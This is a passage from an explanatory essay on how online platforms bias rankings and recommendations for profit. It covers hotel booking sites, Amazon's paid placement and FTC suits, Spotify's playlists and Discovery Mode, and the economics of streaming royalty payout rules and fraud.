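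The opposite effects of a high price suggest that the two sites balanced margins and value differently. Booking.com's ranking is consistent with giving weight to income per booking, while Expedia seems to have favoured cheaper rooms, even though both earned commissions. Hunold and colleagues caution that they could not precisely measure each room's chance of being booked, so they cannot tell whether the two companies punished hotels for undercutting the sites' prices or predicted that those hotels would get fewer bookings.

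The distinction matters little to hotels, since a lower position discourages discounts either way. Several European countries had banned or restricted contracts that stopped hotels from charging less elsewhere, because such contracts can keep commissions high. Expedia's penalties were larger in France and Germany, where the authorities had acted against these contracts, than in the other countries. One would expect this if ranking had partly replaced the contracts.

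### Paying for a higher place

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, similarly alleging that it sends sellers to the bottom of search results if they charge less on other sites, according to the trade magazine INVISION. The FTC also alleges that Amazon biases results towards its own products and replaces ordinary results with paid listings.

These are still allegations. Judge John Chun let the FTC's case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He later set the trial for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

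Paid placement lets a shop earn money from a search even if nobody buys anything. If 3% of shoppers click on a kettle, and one click in ten leads to a sale with a $6 margin, the shop earns an average of 1.8 cents each time it shows the kettle. If another seller pays 67 cents a click to put its kettle in the same position, and 3% of shoppers click on that one too, the shop earns about 2 cents per showing from the clicks alone. The shop's need to make a sale no longer protects the buyer, because the shop now also earns money from advertising.

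Retail Dive puts Amazon's advertising revenue at nearly $70 billion in 2025, most of it from search advertising. In the shopping searches that Farronato and colleagues recorded, about 23% of the products that appeared alongside Amazon's brands were sponsored. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) found that both Amazon and its rival Flipkart promoted their own brands in sponsored results in India, though Amazon did so much more.

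A second FTC case, filed in 2026 with 22 state attorneys general, concerns how Amazon prices its search advertising, including the Sponsored Products that appear among search results (SiliconANGLE's *FTC, 22 states sue Amazon over e-commerce advertising practices*). The plaintiffs allege that Amazon added hidden surcharges in its advertising auctions, affecting more than a million brands and bringing in tens of billions of dollars. Retail Dive reports that the complaint quotes internal documents warning that disclosure could cause "irrevocable damage to advertiser trust".

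Amazon denies deceiving anyone. It says it runs a second-price auction, in which the winner pays about as much as it takes to beat the next bidder and never more than its own bid. It also says it puts an ad's relevance before the highest bid. In a simplified version, seller X bids $2 a click for a product that shoppers click 1% of the time they see it, and seller Y bids $1 for one they click 3% of the time. Y wins because its bid is worth 3 cents per showing and X's is worth 2 cents. Y pays 67 cents a click, just enough to match X.

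If the shop also set a secret minimum of 90 cents, Y would pay 90 cents and still win. Such a surcharge takes money from sellers without changing which product shoppers see, although sellers may recover some of the cost by raising prices. The Next Web judged Amazon's case on consumer harm the stronger one so far. So even if the FTC wins, the verdict may show more about how much sellers overpaid than about whether paid placement gave shoppers worse results.

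### Less browsing and more pressure to buy

A shop that earns only from sales can save customers time without losing income. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, each visit to a recommended product's page replaced 0.63 visits to category pages and 0.14 visits to search results, and the retailer lost nothing from the reduced browsing. A shop that sells advertisements on those pages would lose some chances to show them, so its growing advertising income weakens one of the main benefits of earning money per item.

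When each sale pays, recommenders push users to buy rather than to keep watching. Jannach and Adomavicius describe an online fashion retailer whose customers were significantly more likely to buy a recommended item if the list showed it as discounted. They also cite experiments that found that inaccurate recommendations can distort how much people are willing to pay. A ranker trained on completed orders will favour whatever produces orders, including purchases that people soon regret. Refunds correct some of this because they reduce what the shop earns. If 6% of shoppers buy a dress and half of them return it, a sensible shop treats it as a 3% chance of a sale and subtracts the cost of handling the returns. But people can't return a film they have watched, so a video store loses money from their disappointment only if they rent less afterwards.

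App stores can also profit from the time people spend, even when they are paid per sale. If a store takes a share of purchases made inside games, a free game that people play for months, buying extra lives as they go, can earn the store far more than a better game sold once for $3. Even a store that sold no advertising would then have reason to promote the free game.

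## Do streaming services steer people towards content that costs them less?

A streaming subscriber pays the same fee whichever song or film they choose, but the service may owe more for one than for another. It can't charge extra for the more expensive choice, as a shop could, so it either absorbs the difference or gets people to choose cheaper content, and its recommender can help steer them there.

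Pandora, an American online radio service, disclosed in a royalty case that it steers listeners towards music that costs it less. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) describes Pandora's 2014 deal with Merlin, a coalition of independent record labels. Merlin accepted a lower royalty rate in return for more plays, and the rate fell further as Pandora steered more listening towards Merlin's recordings. Pandora had also run experiments in which it played songs more or less often depending on who owned them. This made very little difference to how many hours people listened.

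### How the threat of steering lowers royalties

Bourreau and Gaudin model a service with no competitors and two suppliers, A and B. The suppliers set their royalties, then the service sets a monthly fee and decides what to recommend, and finally people decide whether to subscribe. Everyone listens for the same amount of time, but tastes range from all A to all B. Subscribers follow the recommendations, and the service is worth less to them the further the mix is from the one they want:

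value to listener = v − t × (share of A recommended − share of A wanted)²

Here v is the value of the ideal mix, and t measures how much listeners dislike a biased one. Suppose v is $10 a month and t is $4. A listener who gets 20 percentage points too much of A loses $4 × 0.2², or 16 cents, and one who gets 50 points too much loses $1.

Now let A charge $4 for a month of listening to nothing else, and B $6. Each percentage point of listening that the service moves from B to A saves it 2 cents. The first few points cost listeners almost nothing, because the loss depends on the square of the bias. As the bias grows, the service has to cut its fee further to keep people subscribed. The most profitable amount is:

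bias = royalty gap ÷ (royalty gap + 2t)

In the example, this is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 percentage points. Someone who wants 30% A gets 50%, and anyone who wants at least 80% A gets only A. In this version of the model, recommendations are biased unless the royalties are equal.

In the model, subscribers are no worse off than they would be with unbiased recommendations, because they know about the bias before they join and the fee falls to compensate them. Those who mostly want A gain, since they pay less and get nearly the mix they wanted. Real subscribers can't easily tell how far a playlist departs from their tastes, so a real service might not have to lower its fee.

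Steering also keeps royalties down in the model. If the recommender always gave people their preferred mix, a supplier could raise its royalty without losing any plays, so both would charge $10, the most the model allows, and take all the service's income. If the service can steer, a supplier that charges more loses plays, and neither gains by moving away from a royalty of $4. For example, if B raises its royalty to $6 while the other supplier stays at $4, B's share of listening falls from 50% to 32%, and its income per subscriber from $2 to $1.92.

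| Situation | Royalty for A | Royalty for B | Bias towards A | Fee | Service keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed royalties, no steering | $4 | $6 | none | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Fixed royalties, steering | $4 | $6 | 20 points | $9.84 | $5.20 |
| Suppliers set royalties, service never steers | $10 | $10 | none | $10.00 | $0 |
| Suppliers set royalties, service can steer | $4 | $4 | none | $10.00 | $6.00 |
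| Service owns A, B sets its royalty | $0 | $8 | 50 points | $9.00 | $8.00 |

Steering earns the service an extra 20 cents per subscriber when royalties are fixed. If suppliers set the royalties, the threat of steering is worth $6, even if the service never biases its recommendations. Steering could therefore affect what suppliers earn even if an outside audit found no bias.

The threat doesn't work if listeners dislike bias so much that t is at least as large as v. Both suppliers then charge the full $10 again. The threat is also weaker if people can easily search for what they want. If the effort of searching is as unwelcome to a listener as losing 4 cents, the service can't impose more than 4 cents' worth of bias, which is 10 points in this example. Spotify lets people choose any song, so it probably has less room to steer them than an online radio service.

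### Why the type of contract matters

Bourreau and Gaudin assume that the service pays a fixed amount per play. Some leaked contracts did include per-play rates, but music services mostly pay labels a percentage of revenue, which can remove the saving from steering listeners towards cheaper content.

If a streaming service pays one label 0.4 cents per play and another 0.3 cents, moving a billion plays to the cheaper label saves it $1 million. If a service with revenue of $100 million instead puts 65% of it into a single pool and divides the pool by share of plays, moving those plays changes how much each label gets, but the service still pays out $65 million. Extra listening doesn't raise its royalty bill either, whereas under a fixed rate each additional play adds to the bill.

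A service can still save money by shifting plays between labels if the labels have negotiated different percentages. Suppose major labels receive 65% of the revenue attributed to their plays and independent labels receive 60%. Moving a billion plays, or 5% of the total, from the majors to the independents then saves five percentage points of the $5 million attributed to those plays, or $250,000. A service can also save money if a label accepts a discount on particular plays, or if some music comes on cheaper terms from the start. The evidence about Spotify concerns all three possibilities.

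### Did Spotify's playlists favour independent labels?

Spotify's contracts are confidential, but people in the music business widely believe that music from independent labels costs Spotify less. The economist Luis Aguiar told the University of Zurich that the major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) use their market power to get higher royalties per song.

*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) looked for signs that Spotify was steering listeners away from the major labels. It followed 3,267 playlists of new music from spring 2017 to early 2020, and about 520,000 songs that first appeared on them in that period. Spotify's own playlists had about 80% of the followers, and the major labels and other companies ran the rest. Every user saw the same songs on a given playlist, so the study covers the choices of Spotify's playlist curators, not its personalised recommender.

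Aguiar and colleagues measured promotion by counting the followers of the playlists that carried each song. The independent labels' share of promotion for new songs rose from 38% to 55%. Part of this increase can be explained without bias. The number of places on the playlists doubled, from 115,000 to 237,000, and independent labels were releasing more music. Curators used the extra room to try about 4,000 new independent songs a week by early 2020, up from nearly 2,000 in 2017. The number from major labels stayed below 1,000. Because curators tried more independent songs, more of them became popular.

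To test for bias, Aguiar and colleagues compared major-label and independent songs that had received equal promotion, measured by playlist followers. If curators judge all songs by the same standard, the two groups should do about equally well afterwards. If the major-label songs do better, curators must have promoted them less than their prospects justified.

Spotify seems to have favoured independent songs on its playlists. Major-label songs did better there than independent songs with the same promotion, and the gap was about three times as large as on the major labels' own playlists. A simpler comparison also suggests this. Major-label songs were about 14 times as likely as independent songs to reach Spotify's daily global top 200 within a year. They were 13 times as likely to appear on one of the majors' own playlists with at least 500,000 followers, but only 2.6 times as likely to appear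 on a Spotify playlist with that many.

But saving on royalties may not be the reason. Playlists run by other companies favoured independent songs about twice as strongly as Spotify's did, although those companies save no royalties by doing so. Many of them are independent labels, which have their own reasons to promote independent music. Aguiar and colleagues also acknowledge that major-label songs might have an advantage that their data don't capture. Radio exposure could be one, since the majors held about 90% of airplay among the top 100 songs on American radio throughout the period. A song that people already know from the radio could do well on Spotify with little help from playlists.

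The measure of success is also narrow, because the researchers could see plays only for songs in the daily top 200, which account for about a tenth of listening on Spotify. An independent song that found a steady audience below that level counted as a failure, even if Spotify had been right to promote it. But promotion itself produces plays, so favouring independent songs makes them more successful and hides some of the bias.

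The study gives good evidence that Spotify promoted independent music more readily than the major labels would have. Its evidence about Spotify's motive is weaker because Aguiar and colleagues had no royalty data.

Adding a song to playlists with a thousand more followers raised its daily plays by about 6.6, so a playlist with a million followers would add about 6,600. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of Spotify's royalties going to independent labels outside Merlin doubled from 13% to 26%, though Aguiar and colleagues can't say how much of this came from playlists. The trend has since paused. The combined share of plays held by the majors and Merlin rose very slightly in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back*.

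### Discovery Mode

Artists and labels can also offer Spotify a discount through a programme called Discovery Mode, in which they choose songs they want Spotify to promote and give up part of the royalties. Spotify says artists may qualify if they have at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. A song must have been out for at least 30 days and have had at least 20 recent plays in the parts of Spotify where the programme applies. The artist's team picks songs each month for a campaign that starts on the first day of the next month.

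The programme applies in places where Spotify chooses the next song. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised "Mixes". Artists pay nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties when songs in the programme are played in those places. It takes no commission on plays elsewhere.

The commission also applies to plays the song would have had anyway. The artist keeps 70% of the usual royalty on each play it covers, so these plays have to rise by about 43% for the artist to earn as much from them as before. A song with 1,000 plays in those places would need about 1,430. It could break even with fewer if new listeners went on to play the song elsewhere. Spotify earns a commission on each covered play, which gives it a reason to favour these songs even if all songs cost it the same under its ordinary contracts.

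If every artist in a genre joins, none gains an advantage over the others, and all of them pay. Two members of the US Congress, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, wrote to Spotify about Discovery Mode in 2021. In its reply, Spotify (2021) rejected fears of a "race to the bottom" and argued that competition open to everyone was healthier than a system in which only artists with large marketing budgets get promoted. It also denied selling guaranteed placement. Spotify said that Discovery Mode makes it more likely to recommend a song, but that it reduces the promotion if listeners keep skipping the song, and that the vast majority of plays are unaffected.

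Spotify reported that artists in its pilot gained over 40% more listeners on average, and that less popular artists gained the most. But of the 33 songs one artist entered, 14 did very well and the rest had neutral or negative results. Spotify's letter included no comparison with similar artists who stayed out, so some of the growth may have come from tours or new releases. The pilot was also small, and some of the extra plays would probably have otherwise gone to artists outside it. Those gains would shrink as more artists joined.

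Gambato and Sandrini (2025), in *Dance to My Tune!*, model who gains and who loses when a streaming service biases its recommendations. The service has no competitors and gets its music from two labels, a small one and a large one that charges higher royalties. Subscribers choose some music themselves, which takes effort, and let the service choose the rest as background music. They don't expect the service's choices to be biased, but when those choices don't suit them, they choose more music themselves. Bias also lowers the fee they are willing to pay.

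In this model, bias is profitable only if the royalties saved by moving some listening exceed the value subscribers lose. Suppose the small label charges $4 for a given amount of listening, the large one charges $5, and moving this amount from the large label to the small one reduces subscribers' enjoyment by $2 worth. Favouring the small label saves only $1, so the service recommends what people want. If the small label then offers a 30% discount on the extra plays, they cost the service $2.80 and the saving rises to $2.20, so the service favours the small label. Both gain, while the large label loses plays.

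The small label can lose if the service was already favouring it. Suppose moving the same amount of listening costs subscribers only 80 cents, so the $1 saving is enough to justify bias without any discount. The small label would now have to discount plays it was already getting at full price. It might prefer to refuse, but the large label would be glad to join. With a 50% discount, the large label's extra plays would cost $2.50 against the small label's $4, so the service could profitably favour the large label instead. The small label then has to join to avoid being displaced, and it can earn less than before the programme existed. In this example, a 30% discount would be too small to make the threat of switching credible.

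In both cases, subscribers put more effort into avoiding music they don't want, which Gambato and Sandrini count as a clear loss of efficiency. If Spotify was already favouring independent labels, as the playlist study suggests, the second case may be closer to reality, and small labels might be paying for promotion they used to get for free.

The model probably underestimates the risk to artists. Gambato and Sandrini assume that the discount applies only to plays beyond what an unbiased recommender would provide, so a label that gains no plays pays nothing. Spotify takes its commission on all plays in the covered areas, so an artist who joins and gains no plays loses 30% of the royalties from those areas.

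### The payola lawsuit

Critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the old practice of record companies paying radio stations to play their songs. In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in New York, alleging that it marketed its recommendations as personal while undisclosed commercial deals shaped them. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept getting major-label artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber. One would expect the opposite from a service favouring independent labels, but her complaint and the complaint that Spotify favours those labels could both be true, because a commission can make a major-label song more profitable to recommend too. Spotify called the lawsuit "nonsense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*.

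No court has ruled on whether she is right. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl, in *Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), sent her claims to private arbitration because she had accepted terms of use that required it. He also dismissed her claims on behalf of other users, and Music Business Worldwide reports that she can't bring them again. Capolongo put her own damages at $5 to $21, while the fee for starting arbitration is $215. The judge noted that the arbitrator could make the losing side pay the costs, but few people would pursue such a small claim alone.

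The dispute continued after the ruling. In June 2026 a law firm published a page headed *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*, inviting other users with similar claims to sign up. It has since stopped accepting new clients. Legal Newsline reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, has begun investigating whether Spotify and other services took bribes to promote artists. Both disputes are largely about what Spotify told its users, and a later section considers whether better disclosure would help.

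### Music made to be cheap

A service can also arrange for cheaper music to be made. In *Harper's Magazine* in January 2025, the journalist Liz Pelly reported on music by "ghost artists" in Spotify's own playlists. Gambato and Sandrini summarise her article as saying that Spotify may be getting outside companies to produce this music cheaply so that it can promote it in place of more expensive songs. In *Spotify Shifts Payments from Smaller Artists to Big Labels* (2026), the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate concentration, says that an internal Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content creates cheap filler for playlists such as "jazz".

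Spotify rejected similar claims in 2017, saying it had never created fake artists for its playlists and that it paid royalties on all the music in them. That denial is compatible with Pelly's account, in which other companies make the music and Spotify pays for it, but less than it would for other songs.

Bourreau and Gaudin's model predicts the most steering for background music. People who are studying or falling asleep may hardly notice which pianist they are hearing, so t, the model's dollar measure of how much a mismatch bothers them, is low. With a royalty gap of $2, reducing t from $4 to 50 cents raises the most profitable bias from 20 percentage points to 67.

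A streaming service can save money by using cheap music even if it pays labels a share of its revenue. Suppose a service with $100 million in revenue pays each label 65% of that revenue multiplied by the label's share of all plays. If cheap tracks take 1% of plays, the service owes the labels $650,000 less. If it pays half that amount for the cheap tracks, it keeps the other $325,000. Estimating Spotify's actual saving would require knowing how often people hear such music and what Spotify pays for it.

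Listeners who wanted only quiet piano music may lose very little, but other musicians lose plays and income, which could affect the quality of later music. *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) models two sellers who can invest in better content and charge more for it. The service has a reason to promote the cheaper, weaker content, and doing so reduces the reward for investing in quality. Without limits, this bias removes the incentive to invest altogether. In practice, the service can favor the weaker content only so much before subscribers leave or the seller of the better content withdraws it.

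### When a service promotes its own productions

A service that makes its own shows or music owes no outside royalty when people choose them. In the example with suppliers A and B, a service that owns A shifts up to 50 percentage points of each subscriber's listening to A. But B responds to the bias by doubling its royalty, so the service keeps $8 per subscriber, the same as it and an independent A would have earned together. Bourreau and Gaudin find that buying a supplier is profitable only when listeners dislike bias strongly enough that the threat of steering has little effect on royalties.

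This result again depends on royalties that rise with use. Drugov and Jeon (2026) point out in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* that Netflix licenses other companies' films and series for fixed fees. Once Netflix has paid, another viewing of a licensed drama costs it no more in fees than another viewing of its own show. With a fixed fee, the licensed drama in the earlier four-item example would therefore rank above the in-house show.

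In a Toulouse School of Economics paper, Drugov and Jeon show that a service with fixed fees may still have reason to bias its recommendations, because the recommendations affect its next round of negotiations. In their model, subscribers don't know at first whether the service's own content or an outside supplier's suits them better. They learn their tastes partly from the service's recommendations, but can't see whether those are biased. After the first period, the service negotiates a new fee with the supplier and sets new subscription prices.

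When a service recommends its own content, more subscribers come to believe that this content suits them. The service would then lose less if negotiations with the supplier failed, so it can insist on a lower fee. But it also wants subscribers to expect to enjoy the second period, because they will then pay more, and this gives it a reason to recommend whichever content is better on average, even to some people who would prefer the other. Both motives favour the service's own content if that is better, but they conflict if the supplier's is better. The result then depends on the service's bargaining power, meaning its share of the gains from a deal.

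Suppose the service's own content is the better match for only 30% of subscribers. In the model, a service that gets 60% of the gains from a deal recommends its own content to 54% of subscribers. If it gets 80%, that share falls to about 22%, so the bias favours the outside supplier. A powerful service has less to gain from improving its fallback position because it already captures most of the value of a deal. In a one-period version of the model, neither motive exists, and the most profitable outcome has no bias.

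Evidence about real services is thin. Bourreau and Gaudin mention claims that Netflix recommended its series *House of Cards* to most subscribers, whatever they had watched before. They also say that when Netflix rented out DVDs by post, its recommender left out films that were out of stock. This saved Netflix money by steering customers towards discs it already owned, but it also spared them a wait.

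A service may also promote its own shows because they are available nowhere else. Recommending a popular exclusive series may do more to keep people subscribed than recommending a film they could watch on another service. Drugov and Jeon predict that services will favour their own content more as it improves, but an unbiased recommender would also recommend that content more often as it improved.

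## How do streaming payout rules change who gets paid and what gets made?

A streaming service that pays out a fixed share of its revenue owes the same total however it divides the money. But the division affects how much each musician earns, and it can change which music is worth making. Most services pool all the fees and pay by share of total plays, a rule called pro-rata. The main alternative, user-centric payment, divides each subscriber's fee based on what that subscriber plays.

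### Two ways to divide the same fees

Under pro-rata, an artist receives:

pay = all fees × artist's plays ÷ everyone's plays

Under user-centric payment, the service does a separate sum for each subscriber and adds up the results:

pay from one subscriber = subscriber's fee × that subscriber's plays of the artist ÷ all that subscriber's plays

A play normally counts once someone has listened for 30 seconds. Services commonly pass on about 70% of subscription revenue (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023, *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*), but suppose that one passes on all of it. Ann and Ben each pay $10 a month. Ann plays only artist P, 90 times, and Ben plays only artist Q, 10 times. Then somebody opens a third $10 account and uses it to play their own track 900 times.

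| | Pro-rata | User-centric |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann and Ben only** | | |
| Artist P | $18 | $10 |
| Artist Q | $2 | $10 |
| **With the third account** | | |
| Artist P | $2.70 | $10 |
| Artist Q | $0.30 | $10 |
| Account owner's track | $27 | $10 |

Under pro-rata, the owner of the third account turns $10 into $27, and almost all the profit comes out of P's income. Under user-centric payment, the owner gets back only the $10, and would lose $3 if the service kept 30%.

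Pro-rata pays the same amount for every play, so artists whose fans listen a lot earn more. User-centric payment divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber plays, which favors artists whose fans play little else. Before the third account opens, user-centric payment gives Q $1 for each of Ben's plays and P 11 cents for each of Ann's.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero argued in 2023 that an artist should receive at least the fees of subscribers who play nobody else. Pro-rata fails that test here, because Ben plays only Q and most of his $10 goes to P. Three years later, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2026), in *Monotonicity in streaming problems*, found a point in pro-rata's favour. If Ann played P and Q five times each in one month, then P 10 times and Q 90 times in the next, P's plays would double, but its part of her fee would fall from $5 to $1. On a service with millions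 of subscribers, pro-rata would roughly double what P earned from her. (Their tests apply to the popularity score behind each rule, not to the money. If Ann were the only subscriber, P's pay would fall under pro-rata too.)

A service could also split each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists she played. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) includes this rule among its options. If Ann played Q once alongside her 90 plays of P, Q would get half her fee. Artists would then have a strong reason to seek one play from as many people as possible, much as YouTube creators had when the site ranked videos by clicks.

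### Who would gain from a switch

In CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), France's national music centre reported what happened when Deezer, a French streaming service, recalculated its 2019 royalties under user-centric payment. The data covered about 2.5 million users a month. Heavy listeners made up 31% of users, but their plays determined where 69% of the royalties went under pro-rata. User-centric payment would have cut that to 31%, with these effects among others:

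| Group | Change in royalties |
|---|---|
| Ten most-played artists | −17.2% |
| Artists below the top 10,000 | +5.2% |
| Rap | −21% |
| Hip-hop | −19% |
| Rock | +13% |
| Classical | +24% |
| Music more than 18 months old | +6.6% |
| Five largest distributors | +0.8% |

Under user-centric payment, the top ten artists would each have lost hundreds of thousands of euros a year on average. Artists below the top 10,000 would have gained less than €10 each because there are so many of them. The largest distributors would have gained slightly because they control much of the older music. French-produced music would have lost 1.8%, probably because it accounts for over 70% of rap and hip-hop streams but under 35% of pop and rock streams.

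*Alternative payment models in the music streaming market* (Moreau, Wikström and colleagues, 2024) simulated the same switch using a year of data from a leading service in France, covering 154,505 users and 890 million streams. Rap and hip-hop, new releases and superstars lost most, as in the Deezer figures. The researchers identified the listening habits that moved the most money, linked them to six characteristics of songs, and estimated the effect of each characteristic separately. An earlier version, *Implementing a user-centric payment model in the music streaming market*, explains the method.

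Songs by the least popular artists also lost, which seems to contradict the CNM's finding, but the two studies may be measuring different things. The CNM averaged over everyone below the 10,000th artist, while Moreau and colleagues tried to separate the effect of popularity from the effects of genre, age and other characteristics. An artist with a small but loyal following could gain from the switch, while an artist hardly anyone plays could lose.

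Moreau and colleagues also simulated artist-centric payment, a variant of pro-rata meant to pay professional musicians more by giving some plays extra weight. It moved much less money than user-centric payment and did not significantly improve professionals' pay.

Meyn, Kandziora and colleagues combined survey answers from 3,326 people in Germany with data from Spotify. According to the summary by Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, the team estimated that user-centric payment would redirect nearly €170 million a year at Spotify, mostly from mainstream genres to niche ones. Universität Hamburg's *A win for hip hop, a bust for classical music* (2022) estimates that each year pro-rata costs rock €66 million and classical music €30 million, and subsidizes German and international hip-hop by €109 million. Data from a survey panel is less complete than a service's own logs, but both show hip-hop benefiting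 from pro-rata.

### Why short songs earn more

Meyn and colleagues attribute part of hip-hop's advantage to song length. An hour of two-minute songs produces 30 paid plays, compared with 10 for six-minute songs. Jazz, blues and heavy metal therefore earn less than pop, hip-hop and electronic dance music for the same listening time. Hip-hop listeners also tend to listen longer and pay less.

User-centric payment only partly corrects this, because it still divides each subscriber's fee by number of plays. If a subscriber spends one hour on two-minute pop songs and another on six-minute jazz pieces, jazz gets half the listening time but only a quarter of the plays, and so a quarter of the fee. Counting minutes instead would give it half. The CNM planned to test payment by listening time but did not get the data before its deadline.

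Meyn and colleagues also found that songs had become shorter over the previous ten years in almost all genres. Paying by the play gives musicians a reason to shorten songs or split long pieces into several tracks. But we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the change is due to per-play payment, because musicians might also have shortened songs to stop listeners skipping them. A comparison with music released mainly for a service that pays by the minute would be better evidence.

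### What simulations hide

All three simulations take a record of what people played and divide the money differently. They assume that artists would make the same music, labels would promote the same songs and the recommender would suggest them to the same people.

The CNM wanted to examine recommendations but could find no shared definition of a recommended play. Services told it that they aim to satisfy users and have little interest in manipulating recommendations. But the payout rule changes how much a recommendation is worth to a label. Suppose 60 of Ann's 90 plays come from a playlist she leaves on while working. Those plays earn $12 under pro-rata and $6.67 under user-centric payment. Labels therefore earn almost twice as much from them under pro-rata, which gives them more reason to make music for that playlist.

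Haampland and colleagues found a similar pattern in 427 million streams from more than 140,000 users in France. As Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero report, user-centric payment shifted money from curated plays, such as those from playlists, to plays that people chose for themselves. This shift might reduce the supply of music made for background listening, but a simulation that holds listening fixed can't test this.

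Lei (2023), in *Pro-rata vs User-centric in the music streaming industry*, models artists who do respond. Every subscriber likes a superstar, and some also like a specialist. Both artists can pay to improve their songs, and fans play better songs more often. If a quarter of subscribers like the specialist and both artists face the same costs, Lei's formulas give these results:

| | Pro-rata | User-centric |
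|---|---|---|
| Specialist's share of royalties | 20% | 12.5% |
| Quality of both artists' songs (user-centric = 1) | 2.56 | 1 |

Under user-centric payment, the superstar gets the whole fee from the three-quarters of subscribers who play no one else, however good the songs are. The two artists therefore compete only for the other quarter's fees. Under pro-rata payment, they compete for a share of everyone's fees, so both work harder.

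A simpler explanation for the specialist's higher income under pro-rata is that the specialist's fans play both artists, so they listen twice as much as other subscribers. Pro-rata favours artists with heavy listeners. On Deezer, the most-played artists seem to have had that advantage, since they were the ones who lost from the switch. In the model, "quality" means whatever makes fans play a song more, which could include making it shorter or more repetitive. So although Lei shows that pro-rata can encourage more effort, listeners might not enjoy the result more. Lei also acknowledges that the model treats all listeners as equally keen to keep streaming, and that the proofs cover only special cases.

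### Why services might keep pro-rata

A payout rule also has to keep popular artists on the service. In a model by Alaei and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, artists leave if they earn too little. Under user-centric payment, a star who is especially popular with heavy listeners may earn too little to stay.

In the Ann and Ben example, suppose P could earn $15 elsewhere and Q would stay for $1. Pro-rata pays P $18 and Q $2, so both stay. User-centric payment gives P only $10, so P leaves, Ann cancels, and the service loses half its revenue. Pro-rata can suit the service and both artists, even though it sends most of Ben's money to an artist he never plays. But if Q needed $5 to stay, Q would leave under pro-rata and P would still leave under user-centric payment. The best rule depends on which artists can credibly threaten to leave, and stars probably can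 more often than smaller artists.

Cost could be another obstacle. Spotify told the CNM that user-centric payment would raise its operating costs by 2% to 3%. Deezer, which supported the change, estimated that four part-time engineers could build the system in six months.

### Can pro-rata survive fake listeners?

The third account in the example is a simple case of click fraud. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) describes two real cases. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept. Michael Smith uploaded AI-generated songs and used thousands of bot accounts to play them, and the authorities eventually arrested him.

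Yu defends pro-rata by pointing out that services can detect an account that plays a track an absurd number of times. What matters is how much a fake account can play without the service noticing. Cheating never pays, whatever other artists do, as long as:

undetected plays per fake account ≤ average plays per real user × (1 + fraud premium ÷ (1 − smallest artist's share of plays))

The fraud premium is the difference between what a fake account costs and what artists receive from its fee, divided by what artists receive. Suppose a subscription costs $10, running the bot costs another 50 cents, and the service passes $7 on to artists. The premium is ($10.50 − $7) ÷ $7, or 0.5. For an artist with almost no real plays, a fake account is profitable only if it can play more than 1.5 times as much as an average user. The account in the example played 18 times as much as the average of Ann and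 Ben, so a competent service should have caught it.

Weaker detection makes fraud profitable, but each additional fake play makes every play worth less. Yu shows that this limits the total number of fake plays and calls the result reassuring, but the limit can be very high. With the same costs, if fake accounts can play three times the average without being caught, Yu's formula allows up to three fake plays for every real one.

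Yu also finds that fraud can raise the lowest artist's income, because artists with the fewest real plays have the most reason to cheat. This is a questionable gain in fairness, since the lowest-paid artist in the model could be someone like Smith. A more useful proposal is to calculate part of each payment pro-rata and the rest by the user-centric method. In the example with three times the average, giving pro-rata a weight of no more than a quarter would make fraud unprofitable again.

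Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) show in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* that one widely used payout rule fails to prevent fraud and makes it computationally intractable to detect, meaning that the computation required can grow too fast to be feasible as the data grow. They propose a new rule, ScaledUserProp, which passes all three of their tests for resistance to manipulation.

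User-centric payment makes fake accounts unprofitable to open but makes stolen ones more valuable. The CNM warned that fraudsters might move to the accounts of people who rarely listen, or to unused places on family plans. If a third subscriber paid $10 and played nothing, a thief who used that account to play one track once would collect the whole $10. Under pro-rata, the same play would earn about 30 cents.

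### Rules in force

Spotify announced at the end of 2023 that a track would need at least 1,000 streams in the past year to earn recording royalties. Plays of tracks below the minimum don't count when Spotify divides the pool, so the money they would have earned goes to the tracks that qualify. If a play is worth 0.3 cents, someone who generates 10,000 tracks that get 500 plays each would lose $15,000 under the rule, and a hobby musician with ten songs at 500 plays each would lose $15. The rule makes it less profitable to flood the service with music that hardly anyone plays. Real musicians lose money too, but mostly in very small amounts.

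Yu argues that requiring a minimum number of plays for payment can make fraud worse. A cheat who would have stopped at 800 plays has to buy 200 more to get paid anything, and the extra fake plays reduce everyone else's income. This result assumes that the minimum is only slightly above the number of plays cheats would otherwise have chosen, so none of them gives up. Spotify also began charging for artificial streams, which raises the cost of fraud.

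Deezer launched its artist-centric scheme in France at about the same time, initially for music from companies that had signed up, including Universal and the independent label Wagram, as Music Business Worldwide reported. It follows this formula:

pay = pool × artist's weighted plays ÷ everyone's weighted plays

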